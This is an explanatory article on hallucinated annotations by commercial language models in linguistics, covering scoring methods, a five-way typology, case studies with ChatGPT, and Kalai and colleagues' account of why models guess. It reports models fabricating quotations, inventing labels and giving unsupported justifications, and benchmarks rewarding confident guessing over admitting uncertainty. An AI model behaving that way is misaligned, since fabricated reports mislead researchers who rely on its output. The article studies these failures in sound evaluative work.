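# Hallucination by closed-source language models in linguistic annotation

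## What does a commercial language model do when it annotates a text?

Linguistic annotation means adding labels from a defined scheme to words, spans, sentences or whole texts. A label might mark a word as a verb, a phrase as expressing disapproval, or a sentence as a request. Linguists can then count the labels across a collection of texts (a corpus) and compare, say, newspapers with novels. For decades people annotated texts by hand or with specialised software, but since about 2023 linguists have increasingly used commercial large language models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. These models label quickly and often well. However, some of their annotations are hallucinated, meaning that they contain something that neither the text nor the annotation scheme supports. For instance, a model may quote words that the text does not contain.

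### One sentence labelled three ways

Take the sentence *I'm so sorry I missed your birthday.*

| Unit | Annotation |
|---|---|
| Each word | I (pronoun), 'm (verb), so (adverb), sorry (adjective), I (pronoun), missed (verb), your (determiner), birthday (noun) |
| A span | *I missed your birthday* = REASON |
| The whole sentence | APOLOGY |

The first row is part-of-speech tagging, which gives every word a grammatical category. In the second row, the label applies to a span, an unbroken stretch of text. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) defines a labelled span by a starting position, an end position and a category. Here that is (14, 36, REASON), because the span starts at the fourteenth character and ends just before character 36. The label in the last row is a speech act, which is what a speaker does by uttering the sentence.

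REASON is a label from the scheme in *Assessing the potential of LLM-assisted annotation for corpus-based pragmatics and discourse analysis*, a study of apologies in British conversation by Yu, Li and colleagues (2023). The scheme also has labels for the person apologising, the person addressed, intensifiers such as *so*, and the apologising word itself. Besides the labels, an annotator needs definitions, enough context, and a rule for doubtful cases. For example, Yu and colleagues decided that *he said I'm sorry* is not an apology, because the speaker is only reporting one.

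### Why linguists use language models

A word search would handle that example badly. Yu and colleagues examined 1,000 lines containing *sorry* and found that 98 held no apology, because the speaker was expressing sympathy or reporting someone else's words. The search would also miss people who apologise by saying *oops*. Other speech acts have no telltale word. *We'll arrive by five o'clock* can be a prediction or a promise, and a reader can tell which only from the context.

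In *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation*, Morin and Marttinen Larsson (2025) studied the verb *consider* in two centuries of American English. They wanted cases where it expresses a judgement, as in *they consider him intelligent*, *to be intelligent* or *as intelligent*. The first variant is hard to search for because it has no *to be* or *as*. OpenAI's GPT-5 first separated these cases from other uses of the verb, then sorted them by variant. It made 143,933 decisions in under 60 hours, at a cost of about $104. A person spending ten seconds on each line would have needed at least 400 hours. When the two linguists checked samples by hand, about 99% of the labels were right.

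Results vary by task and model. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (Tichý, Marklová and colleagues, 2026) tested 48 models on nine tasks, though few models did all nine. The best runs matched about 95% of the human labels for conversational uses of *like* (*my friends have got like nose rings*), compared with a reported 98% for expert annotators. The best model scored about 98% at telling singular from plural in ambiguous Old English nouns, while a small one scored 61%. Estimated prices ranged from $0.00002 to $0.28 per label.

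### From prompt to label

A prompt is the text a user sends to a model, and for annotation it usually contains the guidelines and the material to label. In their first prompt, Morin and Marttinen Larsson defined the judging use of *consider*, gave examples and awkward cases, and set out a test, which was to try inserting *to be* or *as* after the object. *I consider him to be my best friend* works, so the original sentence expresses a judgement, but *they considered the proposal to be* is ungrammatical, so the original does not. They then listed 100 numbered lines and asked for exactly one numbered label per line.

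A language model annotates a text by predicting words. The software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words. As *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) explains, the model then computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it to the text so far, and runs the model again on the longer text. This loop continues until the model generates a special token that marks the end of the response. The loop produces labels such as REASON and quotations from the text in the same way as any other words.

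Some older annotation models attach a label directly to each word of the input. Semin and colleagues point out that a generative model has no explicit mechanism for referring to parts of its input. It can only write more text. To mark the reason in the apology above, it might copy the sentence with tags around *I missed your birthday*, give the character positions 14 and 36, or list the four words beside their category. Other software then has to match this output to the original text, and ordinary generation does not guarantee that they will match. Many programs that run language models can restrict the label to a fixed list, but Semin and colleagues found no comparably simple way to restrict a quotation to words that occur in the input.

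Researchers often ask for an explanation and a confidence estimate along with the label. The model generates these as text too. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, warn that the probability a model writes down may not match the probability it assigned to its answer. The estimates can still be useful. Stated confidence tracked accuracy well enough to identify doubtful items in one run reported by Tichý and colleagues, but not in another, where the model was overconfident.

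### Examples and temperature

A zero-shot prompt gives instructions but no solved examples. A few-shot prompt adds solved examples. Before asking about a new line, it might show *oh sorry mum there you go* with apology tags already around *sorry*. Yu and colleagues settled on ten such examples. The examples change only the text from which the model predicts, not the model itself. According to Jurafsky and Martin, their main benefit seems to be showing the task and the output format, and even examples with wrong answers can improve results. In some tasks they do more. When Tichý and colleagues tagged eighteenth-century letters, including a large set of already tagged letters in the prompt gave about the same overall accuracy as including a detailed tagging manual, but a score that weights rare and common tags equally was about 10% higher with the tagged letters.

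Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. The model starts with a raw score *u* for every possible token, and the software divides each score by the temperature τ before converting the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(u(i)/τ) / Σ exp(u(j)/τ)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens *j*. The textbook chapter *Large Language Models* works this through for the words *So long and thanks for*, with only four possible continuations. At temperature 1 the likeliest word, *all*, has a probability of 0.44. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises that to 0.59, and at 0.1 it is 0.95. At 10 the four words are almost equally likely.

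The same arithmetic applies to labels. Suppose a model gives *we'll arrive by five o'clock* a 60% chance of the label PREDICTION and a 40% chance of PROMISE, each a single token. At temperature 1, a hundred repetitions would yield about sixty PREDICTION labels and forty PROMISE labels. At 0.5 the split would be about 69 to 31, and near zero the model would produce PREDICTION almost every time. Even a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical output. Morin and Marttinen Larsson, who kept the default of 1, cite tests at zero in which accuracy varied by up to 15% between identical runs.

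### Closed and open-weight models

Training a language model sets its weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its predictions. Some developers publish these weights, and anyone with a suitable computer can then download and run the model, which is called an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model withholds the weights, so people can use it only through the provider's website or programming interface.

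The user also interacts with more than a language model. Michaelov and colleagues describe a closed model as a system that takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text. The procedure may include web search, filters on the output, or instructions that the provider silently adds to the prompt. Yu and colleagues encountered such a filter when they used GPT-4 through Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which could not reproduce lines containing offensive words. A provider can also change or withdraw the system, which makes a study hard to repeat.

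Closed models are popular partly because they are easy to use. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Framework of Application Methods for Large Language Models in Language Sciences*, note that a researcher needs only an internet connection and an account. They recommend prompting closed models for exploratory work. For studies that must be reproducible, they recommend training open models further, which takes more expertise and computing power. Accuracy alone is a weak reason to choose a closed model. In the tests by Tichý and colleagues, Google's closed Gemini models led overall, but large open-weight models such as Kimi, Qwen, GLM and DeepSeek were not far behind.

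### Scoring the labels

To find out how well a model annotates, researchers compare its labels with a gold standard, a set of reference annotations usually made by experts. When Tichý and colleagues rechecked their reference labels for 318 *-ing* clauses, they found two mistakes and fifteen cases where more than one label was arguably correct. They suggest treating a model's accuracy as agreement between human and machine annotators.

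Precision is the share of reported items that are right, and recall is the share of right items that the annotator reports. Many studies report the F1 score, which combines the two into one number. In Yu and colleagues' sample, the gold standard contained 121 reasons for apologising. GPT-4 found 108 of them and wrongly marked 6 other stretches of text as reasons, so its precision was 108/114, or 94.7%, and its recall was 108/121, or 89.3%. The two measures can differ much more than this. GPT-4 was right every time it judged that a line contained no apology, a precision of 100%, but it recognised only 70 of the 98 lines without one, a recall of 71.4%.

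Two annotators will sometimes agree by luck, especially when there are few labels to choose from. Cohen's kappa (κ) removes the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators sort 100 sentences into apologies and non-apologies and agree on 80. If each uses both labels equally often, we would expect them to agree on 50 by chance, so κ = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

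The correction matters most when one label is rare. If each annotator finds ten apologies among the 100 sentences, but never the same ones, their raw agreement is still 80%, all of it on non-apologies. Chance agreement is now 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa falls to about −0.11.

### Reliability and validity

Annotations are reliable if repeating the annotation gives the same result, and valid if they measure what the study is meant to measure. A model's annotations can be reliable without being valid. For example, a linguist might want to know how often people apologise in conversation, and use a model that labels every *he said I'm sorry* as an apology. If the model gives the same labels in ten runs, kappa between the runs is 1, but the count is too high because it includes sentences in which the speaker is only reporting someone else's apology.

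In Yu and colleagues' study, GPT-4 wrongly labelled 28 lines as apologies. Twenty of them contained apologies in reported speech, possibly because the prompt had not clearly excluded reported apologies. Tichý and colleagues varied the temperature on the *like* task. At settings of 0 and 0.5, Gemini-3.1 Flash-Lite repeated its own labels exactly, but they were less accurate than those of GLM-5.1, whose labels varied slightly between runs.

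High agreement with the gold standard shows that the model applied the same working definition as the experts, but not that the definition is valid. If the experts had also counted reported apologies as apologies, the model could match the gold standard on every line and the linguist would still overestimate how often people apologise.

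## What do hallucinated annotations look like?

The reported apologies that GPT-4 miscounted did appear in the conversations, but a language model can also report words that nobody said or use a label that is not in the annotation scheme. Researchers call this hallucination, but they define the term in two ways.

### Unfaithful to the text or false about the world

One definition of hallucination is output that is unfaithful to the source text, and the other is output that is false about the world. If a text contains the sentence *Sydney is the capital of Australia* and a model that should quote it produces *Canberra is the capital of Australia*, the output is a hallucination only by the first definition, because it is true but is not what the author wrote. Semin and colleagues note that models tend to "fix" text they should copy, by correcting typos, changing capitalization or even correcting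 factual mistakes.

For annotation, the useful test is whether the output is faithful to the source. A linguist who studies how politicians talk about crime needs to know which words they used, whether or not their statements were true. Most researchers who check model output by hand also compare it with the source. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) reviews 64 manual evaluations of model output, about half of them of summaries. Evaluators checked the output against outside knowledge in only seven papers, and in eleven the reviewers could not tell what it was compared with.

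Unfaithful output may contradict the source or go beyond it. Labelling *I'm not sorry* as an apology contradicts the text. If a model labels *I'm so sorry I missed your birthday* as an apology and adds that the speaker is the listener's brother, the added claim goes beyond the text, because nothing in the sentence confirms it or rules it out.

The definition of a hallucinated annotation mentions both the text and the scheme because an annotation has to be faithful to both. Support from the text can include what a knowledgeable reader infers from it. Curry, Baker and Brookes (2024), in *Generative AI for corpus approaches to discourse studies*, describe a newspaper extract about a country that buried homosexuals alive under walls. An analyst linked the extract to Islam, which it does not mention, because they knew that the Taliban punished people this way. This knowledge helped the analyst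 interpret the extract's words, but it would not have justified adding words to the extract.

### Five kinds of hallucinated annotation

Here are five ways in which a model could go wrong with the birthday apology:

| Kind | Output | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated item | *please forgive me* = APOLOGY | These words are not in the text |
| Altered text | *I forgot your birthday* = REASON | The speaker said *missed* |
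| Invented label | *I missed your birthday* = EXCUSE | The scheme has no label EXCUSE |
| Unsupported label | *your birthday* = INTENSIFIER | The label exists, but these words intensify nothing |
| Unsupported justification | APOLOGY, because the speaker promises to make up for it | The label is right, but the speaker promises nothing |

Alterations to the source text can be trivial or serious. *What Are the Facts?* (2025) used Gemini Flash 2.0 to extract passages from criminal-court opinions and reports occasional hallucinated text, particularly around special characters and uncommon legal terms. In *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025), all the quotations a language model selected came from the original data. The model had shortened one with an ellipsis, as scholars often do, and the human researchers who first published the same quotation had also edited it.

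Invented labels range from misspellings to nonsense. *Special Issue on LLM Fails* (Tu, Brunner and Lang, 2025) collects experiments with disappointing results. In one, Elena Volkanovska used two GPT-4o models and two Llama models to find and classify terms in scientific texts. The invented labels included the misspelling *climate-impats*, labels that looked correct but mixed Latin and Cyrillic letters, and *climate-projects*, which was not in the scheme at all. On texts about biodiversity, the two larger models produced four invented labels and the two smaller ones more than fifteen. In the same issue, Leitner and Rehm used open-weight models to classify German social media posts. The answers included "OPFN", an easily corrected error for "OFFN", and "Zombies", which could not be traced to any label in the scheme.

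An unsupported label is harder to spot, because both the words and the label are real. In *SEER*, Sampath, Aran and Mower Provost (2025) asked 14 open-weight models to mark the words that express emotion in five-sentence passages. Some models marked words as expressing emotion in up to half of the sentences that human annotators had judged neutral.

*LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence of unsupported justifications. Six models, four of them closed, marked propaganda techniques in news articles and errors in computer-generated texts such as weather reports, and gave a reason for each annotation. The researchers judged 216 annotations without knowing which model had produced them, and found 49.5% of the annotations and 50.5% of the reasons fully correct. One model wrote that the data contained no wind speeds, although it did. In other cases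 a model marked a passage as an error and then explained that the passage was accurate. The percentages do not show the models' overall accuracy, because the researchers sampled every category equally, including the rare ones.

### Is a wrong label a hallucination?

Researchers disagree about whether a label that belongs to the scheme but is wrong for the text counts as a hallucination. Morin and Marttinen Larsson call the few wrong labels that GPT-5 gave to *consider* misclassifications. *Metaphor identification using large language models* (2025) likewise treats the differences between models and human coders as ordinary errors, most of them systematic and correctable.

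In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to give phrases in hospital records their codes from SNOMED CT, a large standard list of medical concepts. They call a code a hallucination only if it does not exist, and call a real code for the wrong concept an alignment error. This narrow definition picks out the kind of error that generative models have added, since older classifiers can choose the wrong code from a fixed list but cannot make one up. Checking whether a code exists also requires no medical judgement.

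*Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a competition in detecting hallucinated answers, uses a different criterion. Its guidelines count a fabricated claim as a hallucination if the model presents it as fact, but count a wrong answer as an ordinary error if the model expresses doubt. This distinction is of little use when the model outputs only a label, because a label alone can't express doubt.

The narrow definition has a drawback for linguists. If a researcher asks only for YES or NO on each numbered line, the model has almost no opportunity to invent anything, so its hallucination rate would be close to zero even if it answered at random. It therefore makes sense to also count labels that the text gives no grounds for, but separately from invented ones. Some cases will remain uncertain. GPT-4 had some grounds for labelling *he said I'm sorry* as an apology, since the line contains the words *I'm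 sorry*, but it would have had none for labelling *we'll arrive by five o'clock* as one.

### Omissions and reasonable disagreement

An omission is not a hallucination, because a skipped item has no annotation that could be false, but omissions can be far more common. When the models in Born and colleagues' study had to find the medical terms themselves, even the one that found the most missed nearly half.

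Not every departure from the gold standard is an error. Volkanovska sorted the models' departures by whether the gold standard contained the marked words and whether the scheme contained the label. If the label was valid but the gold standard had nothing marked at that point, Volkanovska called the item a "possible candidate". Some of these were plausible, such as *guinea pig* and *termites* as organisms. The gold standard was also inconsistent in places. It labelled *GCM* (*general circulation model*) as a climate model in some sentences but not in others.

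Kasner and colleagues applied the same check to 108 annotations by paid online workers who had passed a qualifying test, and judged 45.3% of them correct, a slightly lower share than for the models. Only 24% of the characters in the model annotations they considered correct overlapped with a human annotation of the same category, so two annotators can evidently both be right and still mark different words. Schmidtová and colleagues similarly note that low agreement between evaluators may reflect a subjective task rather than careless work.

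A hallucinated annotation lacks support from the words in the text, from a definition in the scheme, or from both. In a reasonable disagreement, each annotator can point to both kinds of support for their label.

### The word "hallucination"

Some people object to the word "hallucination" because hallucinating means perceiving something that is not there, and a language model that processes text does not perceive anything. The model produces wrong words by the same prediction process as right ones, so the word may wrongly suggest a mind that has briefly lost touch with reality. Volkanovska tries to avoid language that makes models sound human, and often puts "hallucinations" in quotation marks, but concedes that this is sometimes hard.

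The word *hallucination* is also vague. Five of the papers that Schmidtová and colleagues reviewed did not define it, and one set of guidelines explained it as "stuff that is not factual". Some researchers prefer *confabulation*, but that term is also borrowed from psychology, where it describes people who fill gaps in their memory with invented details.

The word "hallucination" is well established, and a definition can remove what is misleading about it. Schmidtová and colleagues found the word in 1,405 of 12,418 research papers. "Hallucinated annotation", as defined above, describes a mismatch between the output and the text or scheme, which a linguist can establish without any theory of what happens inside the model.

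### Evaluative words in TED talks

Two early studies show what hallucinated linguistic annotations look like. Both used ChatGPT with versions of GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed.

In November 2023, Imamović, Deilen and colleagues gave ChatGPT the transcripts of 11 TED talks, about 25,000 words in total (*Using ChatGPT for Annotation of Attitude within the Appraisal Theory*, 2024). They asked it to list the words that express an attitude and classify them according to Appraisal Theory, a framework for describing evaluative language. The theory has three broad categories of attitude, each with subdivisions. Affect covers emotions (*hate*), Judgement covers moral assessments of behaviour (*immoral*), and Appreciation covers evaluations of things (*bad* meetings).

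ChatGPT returned 381 items. A linguist who knew the theory judged 21 of them to be false positives, which gives a precision of 94.5%. At least 15 items did not occur in the talks, and there may be more, because the researchers considered it too laborious to check every item. The paper does not state whether these 15 are among the 21. If none of them are, the precision falls to 345/381, or 90.6%. Three items had labels from outside the scheme, "difficulty" twice and "ease" once.

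ChatGPT missed far more than it fabricated. In the five talks that the linguist searched for omissions, it correctly found 177 evaluative items and missed 485, a recall of 26.7%. The length of a talk made little difference to how many items ChatGPT listed, with 30 for a talk of 1,010 words and 26 for one of 4,501. When the researchers ran the same prompt again, those numbers changed to 16 and 50.

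Splitting the talks into parts increased the number of items ChatGPT returned. For the history talk, it gave 27 correct items from the whole text, 50 items from two halves, and 92 from three parts. The real improvement was probably smaller, because the counts for the split texts include wrong items. The researchers also changed the prompt to ask for the context of each item, so splitting may not explain the whole increase. For one talk, ChatGPT returned fewer items from halves than from the whole text, but more from thirds.

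ChatGPT included the relevant passage with some of the fabricated words. It listed *astounding* beside a speaker's question about how the word *scientist* could not have existed until 1833, and *unequal*, labelled Judgement, beside the words *wealth disparity in this country*.

*Unequal* is a hard case. The speaker did not use the word there, so the item is fabricated. But the linguist had also marked *wealth disparity* as a Judgement, so ChatGPT had found a real evaluation and put it in the right broad category. Imamović and colleagues suggest that such items may indicate that ChatGPT can recognise implicit evaluation, but say this needs more research.

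Whether the error matters depends on what the linguist is counting. *Unequal* adds a correct instance to a count of how often speakers criticise society, but a count of the words they use to do so gains an adjective the speaker did not choose and misses the noun phrase they used. Imamović and colleagues report that about 59% of the evaluative items ChatGPT recognised were adjectives, and substitutions like this one would inflate such a figure.

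Some labels in the study are also debatable. In a passage about *a caring doctor*, ChatGPT classified *caring* as Affect and the linguist as Judgement. The researchers consider ChatGPT wrong because calling a doctor caring is a moral assessment and does not directly express an emotion. That is a good reading of the theory, but *caring* is also related to emotion. The study had only one human annotator, so it cannot show how many trained linguists would have agreed with ChatGPT.

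### Three corpus studies repeated with ChatGPT

Curry and colleagues used ChatGPT to repeat parts of three published studies, each of which at least one of them had helped to write.

The first task was to group 72 frequent words from an online forum about diabulimia, an eating disorder in which people with diabetes take less insulin to lose weight. Most of ChatGPT's groups made sense. It put *problem* under emotions, although forum members had mainly used the word as a euphemism for diabulimia. That is hardly a hallucination, since ChatGPT had received only a list of words, with no information about how people had used them. Its classification of *will*, *without* and *young* as "social interaction markers" is harder to justify.

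The second task used concordance lines, which show each occurrence of a search word with a few words on either side. The researchers gave ChatGPT 106 lines containing *homosexuals*, all from British newspaper articles about Islam, and asked how many related Islam to homosexuality. The original analyst had found eight. ChatGPT returned seven, none of which were among the analyst's eight. One was about the length of homosexuals' index fingers. Another contained the word *Islam*, but only as a surname in the legal case *Shah and Islam*.

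ChatGPT also misquoted a line, replacing *made* with *move*. In the same annotation, it explained that the line referred to hatred of homosexuals "in relation to Islam", although the line did not mention Islam and came from an article about a British law. Curry and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT mixed up information from different lines. When they asked it to try again at a lower temperature, it picked out five lines, four of them new, then said that none of the five was directly related to Islam.

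The third task was to find direct and indirect questions in extracts from five economics articles. The original study had found 47 questions. ChatGPT reported 42:

| ChatGPT's 42 questions | Number |
|---|---|
| Also in the original study | 28 |
| In the extracts, but not among the original study's questions | 5 |
| Fabricated | 8 |
| Duplicated | 1 |

ChatGPT also missed 19 of the original 47 questions. The eight fabricated questions came from three of the five extracts, with four in a single extract. ChatGPT made one of them by copying a statement about regions with high transport costs and adding "true?" at the end. This counts as fabricated because the researchers were counting questions and the author had not asked one, though almost every word is authentic and it could otherwise pass for altered text. The duplicate came from ChatGPT listing the same sentence twice, once with its opening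 word *First* and once without. In at least one case ChatGPT also invented a label, shortening the category "asking real questions and pointing forward" to "pointing forward".

### Why hallucination rates are hard to compare

ChatGPT fabricated about 4% of the items for the TED talks (15 of 381) and 19% for the economics articles (8 of 42). These rates are not directly comparable, partly because the first task asked mostly for single words and the second for whole sentences, which offer more chances to make a mistake. If a model changed one word in a hundred at random, 1% of one-word items would be wrong, but about 18% of twenty-word sentences (1 − 0.99²⁰) would contain an error.

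Output format may also matter. Sampath and colleagues measured how often the emotional words a model reported were missing from the text, ignoring differences in punctuation and capitalization. When models listed the words separately, the three worst models, all small, had rates between 12% and 16% on single sentences. When models instead copied the whole text and marked the words in it, no rate exceeded 5%. But only larger models were tested this way, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the format.

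Reported hallucination rates also vary with how closely a quotation must match the text. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract facts from climate research papers and quote evidence for each one. When quotations had to be at least 80% similar to the source, 7.74% failed. With a threshold of 70%, and without passages about tables and figures, only 0.63% failed. A loose threshold also lets serious changes through. The statement that ChatGPT turned into a question by adding "true?" would pass at 80%, since nearly all its characters match the original.

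Hallucination rates also depend on whether repeated codes are counted each time. In Born and colleagues' study, when models had no list of candidate codes to choose from, 11% to 19% of all the codes they gave were not in the official list. Counting each different code only once raises the range to 19% to 55%, because models repeated the correct codes for common conditions many times, while most of the invented codes appeared only a few times. Both ranges include some codes that were not invented but had been withdrawn or came from other national editions. When software first retrieved five likely codes for each term and the model chose among them, invented codes almost disappeared. Most of the researchers work for a company that sells a competing system, which is a reason for caution about their comparison of accuracy. This matters less for the hallucination rates, which depend on whether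 a code appears in the official list.

Some studies count how many responses contain a hallucination. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), which tested chatbots on questions about a set of documents, 40% of responses from each of ChatGPT and Gemini contained at least one. But Gemini's faulty responses contained four hallucinations on average, and ChatGPT's contained 1.5. Across all responses, the average was 1.6 hallucinations for Gemini and 0.6 for ChatGPT.

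Finally, a study may remove fabricated items before anyone counts them. *LEMON* (2026) used a language model to mark unsupported passages in other models' answers, and discarded any marked passage that its software could not find in the answer. This is a sensible way to clean data, but a precision score calculated afterwards would not include the discarded passages as errors.

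## Why do language models hallucinate when they annotate?

A model may hallucinate an annotation because it lacks knowledge, such as what a rare category means. It may also misreport a text it has in full, as when ChatGPT listed *astounding* for a TED talk that did not contain the word. These failures probably have different causes. The mathematical explanation of hallucination in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) fits missing knowledge better than misreading.

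### Generating statements and judging them

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text in a huge collection. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant, partly by rewarding good answers. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

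Their explanation starts from a simpler task they call Is-It-Valid, in which the model judges whether a statement is valid. Half of the test statements are valid ones of the kind found in the training data, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can do this task, because it assigns a probability to every statement, and statements above a certain threshold can be classified as valid.

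A model that is bad at judging statements will also generate errors. If it gives an error a high probability, it will sometimes produce that error. If it gives valid statements too little probability, the rest has to go somewhere, and much of it goes to errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model generates an error.
- err_iiv is the share of statements that the model misjudges in the Is-It-Valid task.
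- |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of plausible errors. The threshold in the task is 1/|E|.
- δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. It compares the total probability of all statements above the threshold according to the model with their total probability in the training distribution, and is the difference between the two.

When the model answers questions, |V|/|E| becomes the largest number of valid answers to any question, divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so the fraction is about 0.005. Suppose the kind of text the model learns from always gives a date, but certain people's birthdays are missing from the training data. The model can't tell right dates from wrong ones for these people, so it misjudges about half of the statements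 about their birthdays. The bound is then 2 × 0.5 − 0.005 − δ, so unless δ is large, the model is wrong almost every time.

Pretraining keeps δ small because it trains a model to match how often things occur in the training data. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but its δ would be close to 1 in this example. Post-training can make a model less calibrated, so Kalai and colleagues do not consider hallucination inevitable.

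The proof assumes that the training data contain no errors. Real data do, which should make matters worse.

### Facts that appear once

Language models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns that birthdays lack. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares learning birthdays to labelling photos of pets with each pet's birthday. Even a very good model couldn't do this reliably, because the photos don't show when the pets were born.

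Kalai and colleagues show that, for arbitrary facts like these, the error rate after pretraining is at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, minus δ and some small corrections.

The bound relies on a statistical estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If many items in a sample occur only once, the sample probably missed many more. Corpus linguists use the same reasoning to estimate how many new words a larger corpus would add, based on the words that occur once in the corpus they have. In the proof, which is in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the unavoidable errors concern questions that the training data never answered. The once-seen facts only indicate how many such questions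 there are, so the bound does not mean that the model gets those particular facts wrong.

### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to answer "I don't know" instead of guessing, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, even a wild guess has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

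They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and scoring it accordingly. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model whose answer has a probability *p* of being right can then expect

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

points, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than 0.75. Take the model that gave *we'll arrive by five o'clock* a 60% chance of being a PREDICTION. Under ordinary grading that label would earn 0.6 points on average. With the penalty it would lose 0.6, so the model should abstain. The 2025 paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which would make guessing worthwhile above two-thirds. The correct figure appears in the later journal version by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes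 hallucinations*.

For that version, the researchers also gave two OpenAI models 4,326 short factual questions, first without comment and then with the information that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should guess if unsure:

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no comment | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
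| GPT-5-mini, no comment | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gives more than three times as many wrong answers. Telling GPT-5-mini to guess produced almost ten additional wrong answers for each additional right one.

An annotation prompt that demands a label for every item is also an instruction to guess. Its effect would probably be milder than in the experiment, because a guess among five labels is right far more often than a guess at an obscure fact. But the experiment shows that such an instruction can strongly affect the behavior of a model that would otherwise have declined to answer.

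Telling a model that wrong answers lose points helps only partly. Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with explicit penalties. The models generally abstained more as the penalty rose, but with a penalty of 3 points all four had negative scores, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

The researchers then had each model answer twice and abstain if its two answers disagreed. Without a stated penalty, this reduced GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% to 14%, but also its right answers from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the method. This shows that accuracy scores create a bad incentive, but not how much that incentive contributes to hallucination in today's models, because nobody outside the companies can see how they choose between model versions.

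### Choosing from a fixed list of labels

Kalai and colleagues also prove a bound for multiple-choice questions, which resemble annotation with a closed set of labels:

err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) · opt(G)

Here *C* is the number of choices, *G* is the set of all Is-It-Valid judges that one could build from a given type of language model by varying its weights and the threshold, and opt(*G*) is the error rate of the best of them. Suppose the best judge is wrong 10% of the time when deciding whether a sentence's proposed label is right. With five labels in the scheme, any model of that type must then mislabel at least 2 × 0.8 × 10% = 16% of the sentences. If the best judge is wrong half the time, the bound is 80%, the error rate of choosing among five labels at random.

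This bound has no δ, so it also applies to models after post-training. A fixed list of labels can keep a model from inventing labels, but a model that can't tell the right label from the wrong ones will still put unsupported labels on real text. The theorem doesn't prove that longer lists cause more errors, since opt(G) may change with the scheme.

The multiple-choice bound assumes that every item has exactly one right label and that the model must choose one. With an UNCLEAR option, only the general bound applies, and it is weak for short lists. If there are five labels and UNCLEAR is always acceptable, each item has two valid answers and four wrong ones. Subtracting 2/4 makes the bound negative unless the model misjudges more than a quarter of the statements. When the bound is negative, it doesn't imply any errors, because the model can abstain.

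Real models may not use such an option well. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026), which studies questions whose listed answers are all wrong, distinguishes between telling a model to abstain if it is unsure and telling it to abstain if no listed answer is correct. An annotation scheme may need both instructions, because *ouch* is clearly neither a PREDICTION nor a PROMISE, whereas *we'll arrive by five o'clock* could be either. An extra option can also cause unnecessary abstentions, as *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) concluded after comparing prompts with and without an "unknown" answer. The researchers later warned that they had used privately hosted models that performed very differently from the public versions, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

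### Guessing what a category means

Kalai and colleagues' account fits best when a prompt names a category without defining it. For example, a model's training data probably contains few analyses that use the finer subdivisions of Appraisal Theory. Annotation projects also involve arbitrary decisions, such as not counting reported apologies as apologies. Like birthdays, these decisions follow no pattern that a model could learn from other texts, but the researcher knows them and can put them in the prompt.

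Specialist terms that also have everyday meanings are another risk. *Appreciation* usually means gratitude or enjoyment, but in Appraisal Theory it also covers criticism of things. The everyday sense must be far more common in training data. According to *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), earlier research found that ambiguous prompts and reliance on frequent patterns can both increase hallucination. A model might therefore apply the everyday sense even if the prompt defines the technical one.

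OpenAI's summary suggests why partial knowledge could be especially troublesome. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, but a model with a little knowledge has to estimate how reliable its answer is. Most large models were probably trained on some text about Appraisal Theory, so they are in the more difficult position.

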